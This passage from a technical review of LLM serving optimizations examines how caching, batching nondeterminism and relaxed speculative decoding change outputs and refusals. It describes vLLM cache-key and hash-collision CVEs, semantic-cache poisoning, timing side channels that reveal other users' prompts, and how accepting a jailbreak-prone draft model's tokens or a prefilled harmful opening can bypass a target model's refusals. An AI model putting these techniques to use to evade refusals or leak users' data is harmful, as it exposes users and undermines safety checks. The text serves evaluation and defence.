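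- The adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes a shared model for one customer or task. If the key omits it, one customer's specialization can affect another's replies. *Efficient Multi-Adapter Serving via Activated LoRA Cache Reuse* (2025) describes a safe exception for adapters that only take effect from a certain point in the text. Entries from before that point are the same as the base model's, so the two can share them.
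- Numerical precision. If the cache holds fewer bits than the fresh computation produces, a reply can depend on whether the prompt was already in the cache. Gu and colleagues saw signs of this in an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Faster responses, which suggested a cache hit, differed from normal ones by about 0.0001 to 0.00001 per coordinate. They suspect lower-precision storage but couldn't confirm it.
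- Images and any other input. The text tokens may be identical while the pictures differ.

Leaving the requester's identity out of the cache key does not change the output, but it creates the privacy problem described below.

### Faults in serving software

Several of these omissions have happened. According to Red Hat (2025), an early version of vLLM built its cache keys from token numbers alone. Every image was represented by the same placeholder, so a question about one image could retrieve the cached result for another. A later design added a hash of the image to the key, but at first the hash covered only the pixel values, not the width and height. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) explains that a 30-by-100 image could therefore have the same hash as a 100-by-30 image with the same sequence of pixels. Version 0.9.0 fixed this fault, which had been present since 0.7.0. In a model that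 screens images for prohibited content, either fault could produce a verdict based on the wrong image.

The hash function can also be at fault. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, concerns vLLM's use of Python's built-in hash. The first block has an empty value in place of a predecessor, and since Python 3.12 the hash of that value has been a known constant. This made it easier to construct a prompt with the same hash as one already in use, so that another user's reply would draw on the wrong text. Accidental collisions are much less of a concern. With a well-mixed 64-bit hash, the chance of any collision among a million blocks is about 1 in 37 million.

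Version 0.7.2 fixed the problem, and since version 0.11 vLLM has used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, by default. SHA-256 adds very little time. In the forum post *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a user measured 3.64 milliseconds for hashing 50,000 tokens, compared with 0.83 milliseconds for the old function. vLLM still offers a faster, non-cryptographic hash, with a warning that collisions could leak private information, so a record of the served configuration should include this setting.

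hibukipanim (2024), in *[Bug]: prefix-caching*, reported that internal evaluation scores fell significantly when prefix caching was on. To reproduce the problem, hibukipanim sent 16 random prompts to two servers, one with caching and one without. The replies matched in the first run, but five differed in the second, when the cache already held the prompts. An evaluator who sends each prompt once to a freshly started server could miss such a fault. By December 2024 the scores with and without caching were nearly the same again, but participants in the discussion never agreed on an explanation.

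Other faults might appear only when several requests overlap. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM and another serving program, SGLang, with automatically varied patterns of simultaneous requests. They report 15 vulnerabilities, though their table adds up to 13. Seven of those 13 involve corrupted or poorly isolated state, and the developers confirmed all seven. In the main example, a model solved mathematics problems correctly when they ran alone or beside an ordinary request, but gave fluent wrong answers when they ran beside a particular kind of request. Standard safety tests don't create such overlaps.

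However, the main example is weaker evidence than it first appears. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) lists the vulnerability as disputed and notes that the proposed patch didn't fix it. A third party quoted by Tenable suggests that the server may have grouped the requests differently, which can change rounding. One of the paper's own results fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues describe a wrong value as copied from another request, but the corrupted output stayed bit-for-bit identical when they replaced that request's text with unrelated material. But the stable results beside ordinary requests suggest a more specific cause. The case doesn't establish that text leaked between users. The other six findings are unaffected by the dispute.

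### Reusing an answer to a similar question

*Semantic caching* stores finished answers and reuses them for similar questions. A small embedding model turns each question into a vector, and the program compares vectors by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity to an earlier question exceeds a threshold, the program returns the earlier answer without running the language model.

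Reusing a stored reply is an approximate optimization with no built-in limit on the error. Even for an identical request, it is fully exact only when the model would give the same reply every time. If the model samples its replies, a stored reply still has the right distribution, but everyone who sends that request gets the same reply instead of an independent one.

Suppose someone asks, "How do I find a tracker hidden on my car?" The model gives a helpful answer that lists the usual hiding places, and the cache stores it. Two new questions arrive:

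- "I think my ex is following me. Could there be a device on the car?" This person should get the stored answer.
- "How do I hide a tracker on my ex's car?" The model should refuse.

Imagine an embedding with three coordinates, for topic, purpose and wording. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, without such neat meanings.)

| Question | Topic | Purpose | Wording | Similarity to stored question |
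|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: find a tracker | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Worried about being followed | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.39 | 0.82 |
| Hide a tracker | 0.96 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The last question reverses the purpose, but the similarity score mostly reflects the topic. At a threshold of 0.8, both people get the stored answer, and the stalker learns which hiding places to avoid. At 0.9, only the stalker gets it. No threshold gives the frightened person the stored answer while sending the stalker's question to the model. If the stalker asks first, the cache may store a refusal and return it to someone who needs help. The model's tested refusal rate does not measure these replies, because they depend on what other people asked earlier.

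Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) that if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one. Such overlaps are common, and *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes the scores of correct and incorrect matches as overlapping heavily. In one test in *TweakLLM* (2025), about 10% of reused answers were wrong at a threshold of 0.70. A stricter setting reduced this to 3%, but the cache then found only about a fifth of the valid matches. Prompts that share a template are even harder to match correctly. In a test with no repeated prompts in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), every answer that the program GPTCache reused was wrong.

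*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) found that a cache with a loose matching threshold gave wrong answers to 11% to 34% of all requests. The true rates are probably lower, because a human check showed that the benchmark labels were unreliable for very similar questions. The paper also tested a second model that checks uncertain matches before the user sees the answer. At equal error rates, a perfect checker would let the cache answer another 20 to 28% of requests. An off-the-shelf checker added only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points on one dataset and made results worse on another. Training the checker on the same kind of questions improved results on three datasets but made them worse on customer-support messages spanning several years, in which the share of valid matches changed over time. These tests measured answer correctness in general. For safety, a checker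 would also have to recognize when two questions about the same subject call for different decisions.

An attacker can also exploit the overlap by getting the model to produce a bad answer that the cache then gives to other users. Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose a defense that checks the stored question for extra text that influenced the answer. It blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries while wrongly rejecting 5% of legitimate ones.

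### Reusing text chunks in a new place

A less obvious approximation is to reuse keys and values for passages that are not at the beginning of the prompt. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program adds relevant documents to the user's question. The same documents may appear in many combinations and orders, so prefix caching rarely finds a match. Some systems process each document separately, store its keys and values, and join the stored pieces when a prompt includes those documents.

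The result differs from ordinary processing because the second document's entries should depend on the first document but were computed without it. *CacheBlend* (2024) shows that correcting the positions doesn't solve this, and gives an example in which the model answers wrongly because the documents were processed separately. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) distinguishes this reuse from prefix caching, which is equivalent to ordinary processing. *CacheClip* (2025) describes a second cause of error. Models attend unusually strongly to the first few tokens of a text, and joining separately processed documents creates several sets of these first tokens.

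A common remedy is to recompute some of the tokens. According to *SIFT* (2026), CacheBlend recomputes the roughly 20% whose first-layer values deviate most. This reduces the error but does not eliminate it. *KVFocus* (2026) chooses the tokens differently and reports that the first output token arrives 2.22 times sooner on average, with an 18% loss in quality.

That loss can't be converted directly into a refusal rate, but the mechanism is relevant to whether the model obeys system instructions. For example, the instructions might tell the model to treat retrieved documents as untrusted. In ordinary processing, those instructions influence the keys and values of every document. With separately stored documents, they can influence the reply only through the tokens that the server computes afresh, so tests with ordinary processing don't cover this arrangement.

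### What response times reveal

Even a perfect cache changes when the reply begins. If users share a cache, an unusually fast response can reveal that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers with prompts of 5,000 tokens. They detected caching at eight and sharing among all users at seven. At least five providers made changes after being notified, so these figures no longer describe current practice. The test can also miss caching, as it did at DeepSeek, which openly reported cache hits that weren't detectable from response times.

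Researchers disagree about how much an outsider can learn from cache timing. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts token by token, and the timing signal fell to chance level as prompts got short. They think prompts that add a few private details to a standard template are more exposed. *Mirage* (2026), however, lists three studies that recovered prompts through cache timing.

The most direct defense is a separate cache for each user or organization. vLLM supports this with a *salt*, an extra value in the first block's hash, so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. Its documentation describes this protection as having no effect on performance, but *Mirage* points out that separate caches give up the benefit of shared prefixes. That loss is small if users rarely send the same long text and larger if they all start with the same long instructions. A provider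 can also delay cached replies to match the timing of uncached ones, which removes the speedup for users but still saves computation. *Mirage* proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising the timing only when traffic looks like probing, which requires the system to detect probing as it happens.

Speculative decoding also leaks information, even when its output is exact. When the draft model guesses well, the server sends several tokens at once; otherwise it may send only one. Encryption hides the words but not the packet sizes, which reveal this pattern. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024), an observer who knew the 50 possible medical questions could use the pattern to identify which one a user had asked. At temperature 0.3, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four drafting methods, compared with 2% for guessing. At temperature 1, it fell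 to 24% for EAGLE but stayed at 99.6% for a method that drafts from stored text. When the observer could learn only from similar questions, accuracy was 20% to 40%. These figures are for short lists of possible questions, and identifying an arbitrary question would be much harder.

The defenses Wei and colleagues tested were incomplete or greatly increased the amount of data sent. Sending tokens in larger groups reduced the attack's accuracy by up to 50%. Random padding reduced it by 70% but made the transmitted content up to 8.7 times as large. Padding every packet to a fixed size reduced it by 98% but made the content 230 times as large. Turning off speculation removes this signal but not all timing leaks. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes a leak that comes from token-by-token generation itself, which no operator can switch off.

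## Rounding differences between mathematically equal computations

Because processors round their results, mathematically exact methods such as strict speculative decoding, prefix caching and batching can still change the text a model writes. Most changes are harmless differences in wording, but a few turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. These variations also limit how small a safety effect a lab can detect.

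### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, adds the other 4 and ends up at 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8 and then 1008, which rounds to 1010:

$$(1000+4)+4=1000,\qquad 1000+(4+4)=1010$$

Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

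Most of the numbers in a forward pass are sums of thousands of products. *Kernels*, the programs that run single operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor, add these products in an order chosen for speed. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-core processor. If four requests arrive together, each core can take whole requests and compute $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. With only one request, one core would otherwise sit idle, so the kernel splits the sum between the cores and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$.

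Thinking Machines found that the differences come from changes in the batch, which depends on the server's load and is outside the user's control. The kernels in a forward pass return the same bits whenever they get the same batch, which rules out the common explanation that parallel cores finish in random order.

In most models, the number and length of other customers' requests affect rounding, but the words in them do not. Some *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks (the "experts"), are an exception. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that some designs limit how many tokens each expert can take. Other customers' tokens can then change the computation itself, not just its rounding.

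Replacing the hardware also changes the rounding. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs add up products differently inside their matrix units, in ways NVIDIA hasn't documented. A provider that runs several generations therefore gets this variation even at a constant load.

### From the last digit to a different reply

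At temperature 0, a small change in the logits changes the chosen token only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. If "I" (the start of a refusal) has a logit of 18.02 and "Sure" has 18.01, a shift of 0.02 can reverse their order. Number formats with fewer digits produce larger shifts and more ties. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, eight times as far as in float16. This may help explain why so many replies changed when Kadadekar switched the models in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* to bfloat16.

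Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, then differed at almost every later position. Longer replies are therefore more likely to diverge. If one token in a thousand flipped to a different one, about 39% of 500-token replies would contain at least one flip.

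Sampling smooths the effect of rounding. If the model complies with a request 2% of the time, a shift of 0.02 in the logit for complying raises the rate to 2.04%. At temperature 0, the same shift has no effect on most prompts but changes whether the model complies on a few. Tests that use greedy decoding can therefore show many changed labels even when the risk to users who receive sampled replies has barely changed.

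### Exact attention in a different order

FlashAttention, a family of attention kernels that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, reorders the arithmetic without skipping any of it. The textbook method writes a large table of match scores to memory and reads it back before averaging the values. FlashAttention goes through the keys and values in blocks and keeps three running quantities: the highest score so far ($m$), a sum of exponentials ($\ell$) and a weighted sum of values ($o$). For a new block with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, it computes

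$$m'=\max(m,\max_j s_j),\quad \ell'=e^{m-m'}\ell+\sum_j e^{s_j-m'},\quad o'=e^{m-m'}o+\sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

and at the end it divides $o$ by $\ell$. Subtracting the highest score keeps the exponentials from getting too large, and its effect cancels in the division.

Suppose there are two keys with scores 1 and 2 and values 10 and 20, each in its own block. After the first block, $m=1$, $\ell=1$ and $o=10$. After the second, $\ell=0.368+1=1.368$ and $o=3.68+20=23.68$, so the result is $o/\ell=17.31$. The textbook method weights the values by 26.9% and 73.1%, which also gives 17.31. The two methods round at different points, so their last digits can differ.

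The block boundaries can also depend on what is already in the KV cache. In an example from Thinking Machines, 80 tokens are cached, 48 are new, and each block holds up to 32. A kernel that handles cached and new tokens separately needs five blocks, while one that handles all 128 together needs four. Prefix caching can therefore change a reply even if every stored number is correct. This could explain why 5 of 16 replies changed in hibukipanim's test of vLLM's cache, though not why evaluation scores fell significantly.

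Some newer models replace part of their attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text. Serving programs use one formula for these layers when reading a prompt and another when writing a reply. The formulas are mathematically equivalent, but *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) found that individual outputs of such a layer differed by as much as 0.25 between the two.

### Getting the same reply every time

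A *batch-invariant* kernel adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. During decode, an attention kernel often divides the stored keys and values among several cores. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

vLLM and SGLang now both offer this as an option. In vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the developers still label it as beta and warn of an unspecified performance cost. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how the option also works above temperature 0. The program ties the random numbers to a seed, so the same prompt and seed give the same reply. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal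 mode, and only one in deterministic mode.

The fixed order slows inference because no single order is fastest for every batch size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the batch size constant. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt on its own and fills empty places in the decoding batch with dummy tokens, so it can keep most of the ordinary fast kernels. CoRun raised throughput by 15% to 324% over vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes a lot of computation when few requests are running.

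Gond and colleagues instead use *verified speculation*. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens normally, in whatever batches are convenient. At intervals it replays a window of, say, 64 tokens in a fixed-size pass. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the next token from the replay and discards the rest. It also overwrites the KV cache with the replay's keys and values. The user sees only tokens that have passed the check. This is speculative decoding with the same model as draft and target, where the two passes differ only in rounding.

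LLM-42 has the advantage of adding work only for the requests that need determinism. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all eleven, reducing total throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415. With LLM-42, throughput was 911. It is less certain how often LLM-42 has to discard tokens. Gond and colleagues recomputed at most 11% of tokens in their main throughput tests, whereas Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured 18% to 45% with other models. The highest figure was for a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps because rounding can send a token to a different expert.

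Measurements of the cost of batch-invariant execution vary widely. Here they are converted to running time relative to normal mode:

| Measured by | Software | Model | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Modified vLLM, September 2025 | Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| LMSYS | SGLang, September 2025 | Qwen, 8 billion | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang 0.5.3 | Llama, 8 billion | 1.3 to 1.6 |
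| Zhao, Yang and colleagues | vLLM 0.25.0 | Three large models | Up to 3.8 |
| Jiang | vLLM with IsoExec, August 2026 | Qwen, 35 billion | 1.3 |

The figure from Zhao, Yang and colleagues is for the least favorable workload. Like Gond and colleagues, they were proposing an alternative to batch-invariant kernels. At the other extreme, *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency with its own kernels. Much of the demand for these kernels comes from reinforcement learning, where one program generates replies and another uses them to update the weights. Rounding differences between the two programs can destabilize training. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (November 2025), a training run without such differences took 2.4 times as long as usual. Nine months later, Jiang's full training step took only 1.25 times as long, though with a different model and training program.

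Another remedy is to fine-tune the model to widen the gap between the top two tokens, which *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) studies. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a lab would have to repeat its safety tests on the fine-tuned model.

Determinism makes a safety evaluation's result reproducible but not necessarily representative. Suppose that under normal load a model refuses a prompt in 992 of 1,000 runs and complies in the other eight. A deterministic test would probably record a refusal every time, while users of the normal mode would still occasionally get the harmful reply. Determinism doesn't guarantee correctness either, since, as Qin and colleagues note, a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

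### Kadadekar's study of batch size and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four linked experiments on whether these differences affect safety. All used temperature 0 and compared the same prompt under different serving conditions. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about social bias. Knowledge and reasoning questions served as controls.

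The first experiment covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 31,410 scored rows, where a row is one prompt compared across conditions. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of rows and capability labels in 0.14%. Most of the apparent changes were scoring errors, so this difference is weak evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidates by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior. In the others, the model had often worded its refusal differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%.

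That is almost the same as the uncorrected rate for capability labels. Knowledge questions with fixed answers leave less room for this kind of scoring error, so the scorer may have caused much of the difference between safety and capability. The correction is rough because it depends on one reviewer.

In the second experiment, which pooled 127,224 records from 15 models, the difference disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and Kadadekar found no detectable link between this share and the type of alignment training. The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91. This strong correlation is unsurprising, since a label can't change unless the text does, but it is useful in practice because comparing texts takes little compute and requires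 no safety classifier.

The third experiment, with 14,250 records, tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the experiment could only have detected a shift of at least about 4.7 percentage points. Kadadekar could confirm for only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch, which would tend to hide an effect.

In the fourth experiment, Kadadekar reran 55 rows whose labels had changed in the first experiment, this time on vLLM 0.19.1. In normal mode, 22 labels flipped again. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels flipped and no replies changed. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused the flips on that software and hardware. The result doesn't show how common such flips are, because Kadadekar chose rows that had already flipped once.

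The experiments conflict on whether the flips make models less safe. In the first, an automated recount found 26 changes from safe to unsafe and 18 from unsafe to safe, a split that chance could easily produce. In the second, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In the third, 28 of 31 flips went from safe to unsafe.

Both lopsided results are too extreme to be chance if every flip is independent, but the flips probably aren't independent. The 31 flips come from three conditions, about ten from each. If the same few borderline prompts flipped in all three, the experiment contains closer to ten observations than 31. The larger experiment has a similar problem, because it tests each prompt at several batch sizes. Kadadekar also describes the scoring of the 31-flip experiment inconsistently, as pattern matching in one place and as a language model's verdict in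 another.

Other evidence suggests that changes in the two directions roughly balance. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tests models on disguised requests, such as ones written with unusual characters. Greedy reruns changed 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts, and the changes nearly canceled out. Only 12% to 58% of the replies were identical byte for byte. So there is no good reason to expect batching to make models less safe in general, though it may do so for a particular model. Kadadekar advises testing refusals at the batch setting that users will get, with capability prompts as controls.

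### Where the noise floor comes from

Because rounding flips some labels even when the weights stay the same, a lab needs to know how many flips to expect before it can blame an optimization. It can measure this by running the same prompts at several batch sizes and counting the changed labels. If a test has $n$ prompts, the churn is $c$, and flips are independent and equally likely in either direction, the shift has a standard deviation of

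$$\sqrt{c/n}.$$

With 1,000 prompts and a churn of 2%, the standard deviation of the change in refusal rate is 0.45 percentage points, so about 95% of reruns would shift the rate by less than 0.9 points. Reducing this margin to 0.1 points would take 80,000 prompts, or about 6,400 if churn were 0.16%. Churn was 0.16% in Kadadekar's study and 4.3% in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, so a lab can't rely on a noise floor measured with somebody else's model, prompts or classifier.

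Deterministic serving would eliminate churn between reruns, but the lab should not use zero churn as the baseline for judging an approximate method. Quantization also perturbs the logits, so it will flip some near-ties in both directions even if the original and quantized models both run deterministically. The lab should therefore vary the batch size with deterministic serving turned off to learn how many prompts are close to a tie.

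Exact methods also need testing, because a proof in real-number arithmetic does not cover rounding or programming errors. Even options designed to remove rounding differences can fail. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19, each with two attention kernels, by comparing complete sets of logits bit for bit. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. The fourth, on SGLang, matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between the logits from writing a text and those from reading it back. On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, all four configurations had mismatches in every kind of test. Many of these differences would not change a token, and Qin and colleagues say they are not necessarily bugs. vLLM's list of validated models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so an operator who checked it would have had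 some warning.

Tests for batch invariance can miss operations that break it, as happened in vLLM. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) describes a test that checks whether speculative and ordinary greedy decoding produce the same text in batch-invariant mode. The test passed 20 times out of 20 on A100 processors but failed intermittently on the smaller L4. Two operations had bypassed the batch-invariant kernels, and on the L4 the resulting differences were large enough to change which token was chosen when the top candidates were nearly tied. The regular batch-invariance tests had missed one of these bypasses because, on the L4, they ran without the compiler that caused it.

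Testers can usually distinguish rounding from more serious faults by looking at the first token that differs. If the two most likely tokens had nearly equal probabilities there, and outputs change about as often overall as they do when the batch size changes, rounding is enough to explain the difference. If the original model gave one token a probability of 95% and the optimized server chose another at temperature 0, the cause is probably a software error.

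## Speculative decoding with relaxed verification

The strict rule makes speculative decoding exact but limits its speed. The program can accept drafted tokens only as often as the two models' distributions overlap, which is 40% of the time in the refusal example. Many of the rejected tokens would have done no harm, because a sentence that opens with "So" instead of "And" can lead to the same correct answer. Relaxed rules accept more of these tokens, but they are approximate optimizations because the output distribution then depends on the draft model as well as the target.

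### Fewer rejections mean more bias

Let $P$ be the distribution of the output token and $R$ the rejection rate. The output can differ from the draft's distribution only through rejections, so the total variation distance between $P$ and $q$ is at most $R$. The distance from $q$ to $p$ can't exceed the distance from $q$ to $P$ plus the distance from $P$ to $p$, which gives

$$R + \mathrm{TV}(P,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{TV}(q,p).$$

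The strict rule has no bias and rejects with probability $\mathrm{TV}(q,p)$, or 0.60 in the example. Lowering the rejection rate by one percentage point adds at least one percentage point of bias. *DIVERSED* (Wang, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple blend of the two models achieves this minimum. The paper's method trains a small network to choose the blend at each position, rewarding it for correct answers and accepted tokens. The network can concentrate the bias where it does little damage to the answer, but it can't avoid the trade-off between rejections and bias.

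Total variation distance also does not measure which tokens gain probability, so two rules can be equally fast and equally biased but differ in how often they let the model comply with a harmful request.

### The rules and what they produce

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) works out the output distribution for the main relaxed rules.

Mixing replaces the target distribution $p$ throughout the strict algorithm with a blend, $wp+(1-w)q$, where $q$ is the draft distribution and $w$ is a weight. The strict proof still applies, so the output follows the blend. If the target complies 2% of the time and the draft 60%, equal weights give a compliance rate of $0.5\times 0.02+0.5\times 0.60=31\%$. A related method, fuzzy speculative decoding, accepts the draft's token wherever the two distributions are close and otherwise samples from the target. Distributions that are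 close overall can still differ greatly on rare events. If the target complies once in 10,000 tries and the draft once in 20, the distance between them may be only 0.05, but using the draft makes compliance 500 times as likely.

Lenience, which Leviathan and colleagues also proposed, raises the chance of acceptance to

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{\ell\,q(x)}\right)$$

for some $\ell$ between 0 and 1, and keeps the strict rule's replacement step. With $\ell=0.5$, the program accepts "comply" one time in 15 instead of one in 30, so compliance doubles to 4%. No token can end up with more than $p(x)/\ell$, however much the draft favors it. A mixture tuned to the same acceptance rate (0.44) has exactly the same total bias, 0.04, but complies 5.9% of the time. The difference is much larger for rare events. Lenience of 0.5 can raise a one-in-a-million token to two in a million at most, whereas an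 even mixture gives it at least half the draft's probability.

A learned judge is a small classifier that can overrule a rejection. AutoJudge labels its training data by inserting the draft's token, having the target finish the reply and checking whether the final answer stays the same. If the judge accepts "comply", the probability of that token rises to the draft's 60%; otherwise it stays at 2%. Labels from mathematics and programming problems give the judge little basis for deciding about refusals. The choice of training data matters even on ordinary tasks. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, changing the judge's training mixture from nine parts mathematics and one part code to the reverse lowered average accuracy from 88% to 63% on a tool-use test, and from 77% to 58% on a programming test.

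Truncation-based rules accept every drafted token in an allowed set $A$, which contains the tokens that the target finds probable enough. In a method called SpecCascade, a token needs a chosen share of the top token's probability. Medusa's *typical acceptance* instead requires

$$p(x)\ge \min\!\left(\varepsilon,\;\delta e^{-H(p)}\right)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the target's distribution, a measure of its uncertainty. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the threshold is normally 5%, and it falls once the target is less certain than it would be among about four or five equally likely tokens. Either way, the output distribution is

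$$P(x)=\frac{q(x)}{\sum_{y\in A}q(y)}\quad\text{for } x\in A,$$

and zero elsewhere. The target decides which tokens are in the set, but the draft decides how often each one appears.

| Rule | Acceptance rate | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Lenience 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Lenience 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Even mixture | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
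| Judge that passes only "comply" | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| At least 2% of the top token's probability | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| At least 5% | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| At least 10% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Some systems add a third model. In *VIA-SD* (Xian, He and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the target model with some layers skipped checks tokens with intermediate confidence and can generate the replacements. As a result, some of the text reaches the user without being checked by the full target model.

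### The cliff in truncation-based acceptance

In the example, "comply" has 2.2% of the top token's probability. If the threshold is just below 2.2%, the program accepts "comply" whenever the draft proposes it, which is 60% of the time. If the threshold is just above, compliance drops to zero. No threshold reproduces the target's rate of 2%.

The danger comes from accepting every token above the cut-off without comparing $p$ with $q$. The cut-off itself is harmless. If a lab applied the same thresholds to the target and kept strict verification, the model would comply 2% of the time or never. Zero compliance is an idealization. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the published cascade rule as checking tokens outside the set against a scaled-down copy of $p$, so compliance would be below 2% but not zero.

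Raising the temperature, which users can often do, can sharply increase how often the accelerated system complies with a prompt. Suppose the threshold is 5% of the top token's probability and the program applies the temperature before the threshold. "Comply" is outside the set at temperature 1, but at temperature 1.5 its probability rises to 7.9% of the top token's, so it enters the set. The target model's own compliance rate would rise from 2% to 6%, while the accelerated system's would rise from 0% to 52%.

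At temperature 0, the target model puts all its probability on one token, so lenience and truncation both reduce to the strict rule. Kadadekar's null result for "typical acceptance" was measured at that temperature, so it is not evidence about typical acceptance when the model samples. Mixing still relaxes verification at temperature 0, where an even blend accepts half of the draft's mismatched tokens.

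Tree drafting makes the jump at the threshold steeper. In EAGLE-3, a recent version of EAGLE, the draft model supplies a fixed list of candidates, and a truncation-based rule always takes the first one in the allowed set. If the draft model's most likely token comes first, the model in the 2% threshold example complies every time instead of 60% of the time. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* proves that a better draft model doesn't remove this distortion. With a single chain, the output distribution approaches the truncated target as $q$ approaches $p$, but with a tree, the output is still one fixed token wherever the truncated target would allow several.

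### How the draft's alignment reaches the user

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a draft model can be much easier to jailbreak than its target. The strict verification rule keeps this weakness from affecting the output, but a relaxed rule lets in some of the draft's compliance with jailbreaks.

Accepting a few compliant draft tokens may be enough to bypass a refusal, because many models refuse mainly through their opening words. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) started replies to harmful requests with ten tokens of a harmful answer. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then gave a harmful reply in 33% of cases, and the less carefully aligned Vicuna did so in 68%. A relaxed rule that accepts a compliant opening from the draft model has a similar effect, because the target model still checks every later token but computes its probabilities from a text that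 has already begun to comply.

*Hibana* (Emara, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a serving program for desktop AI machines, relaxes acceptance only for tokens that are among the target's top two and within one logit of the top token, which means they have at least 37% of its probability. It also limits the increase in any token's probability to a factor of $e^s$, which is 1.65 at its fast mode's setting of $s=0.5$. In the example, only "refuse" qualifies, so the output distribution is exactly the target's.

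Hibana's rule can still have a large effect on borderline prompts. If the target model refuses with probability 0.60 and complies with probability 0.35, a draft model that favors complying can raise the probability of compliance to 0.58. The limit applies to each token separately, so over ten tokens the factors could multiply to almost 150 in the worst case, although the later factors matter little if the target would continue a compliant opening anyway. A safety test of such a rule therefore needs many prompts that the target refuses only some of the time.

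### Measured effects on capability

Most of the measurements concern mathematics, programming and factual questions. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* compares SpecCascade with a baseline that verifies strictly against the target model and uses the same cut-off for improbable tokens. This is the right baseline because discarding those tokens can improve accuracy by itself, and earlier comparisons included that gain in the acceptance rule's measured effect. SpecCascade's accuracy was 0.38 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.67 points lower on the much harder AIME competition problems.

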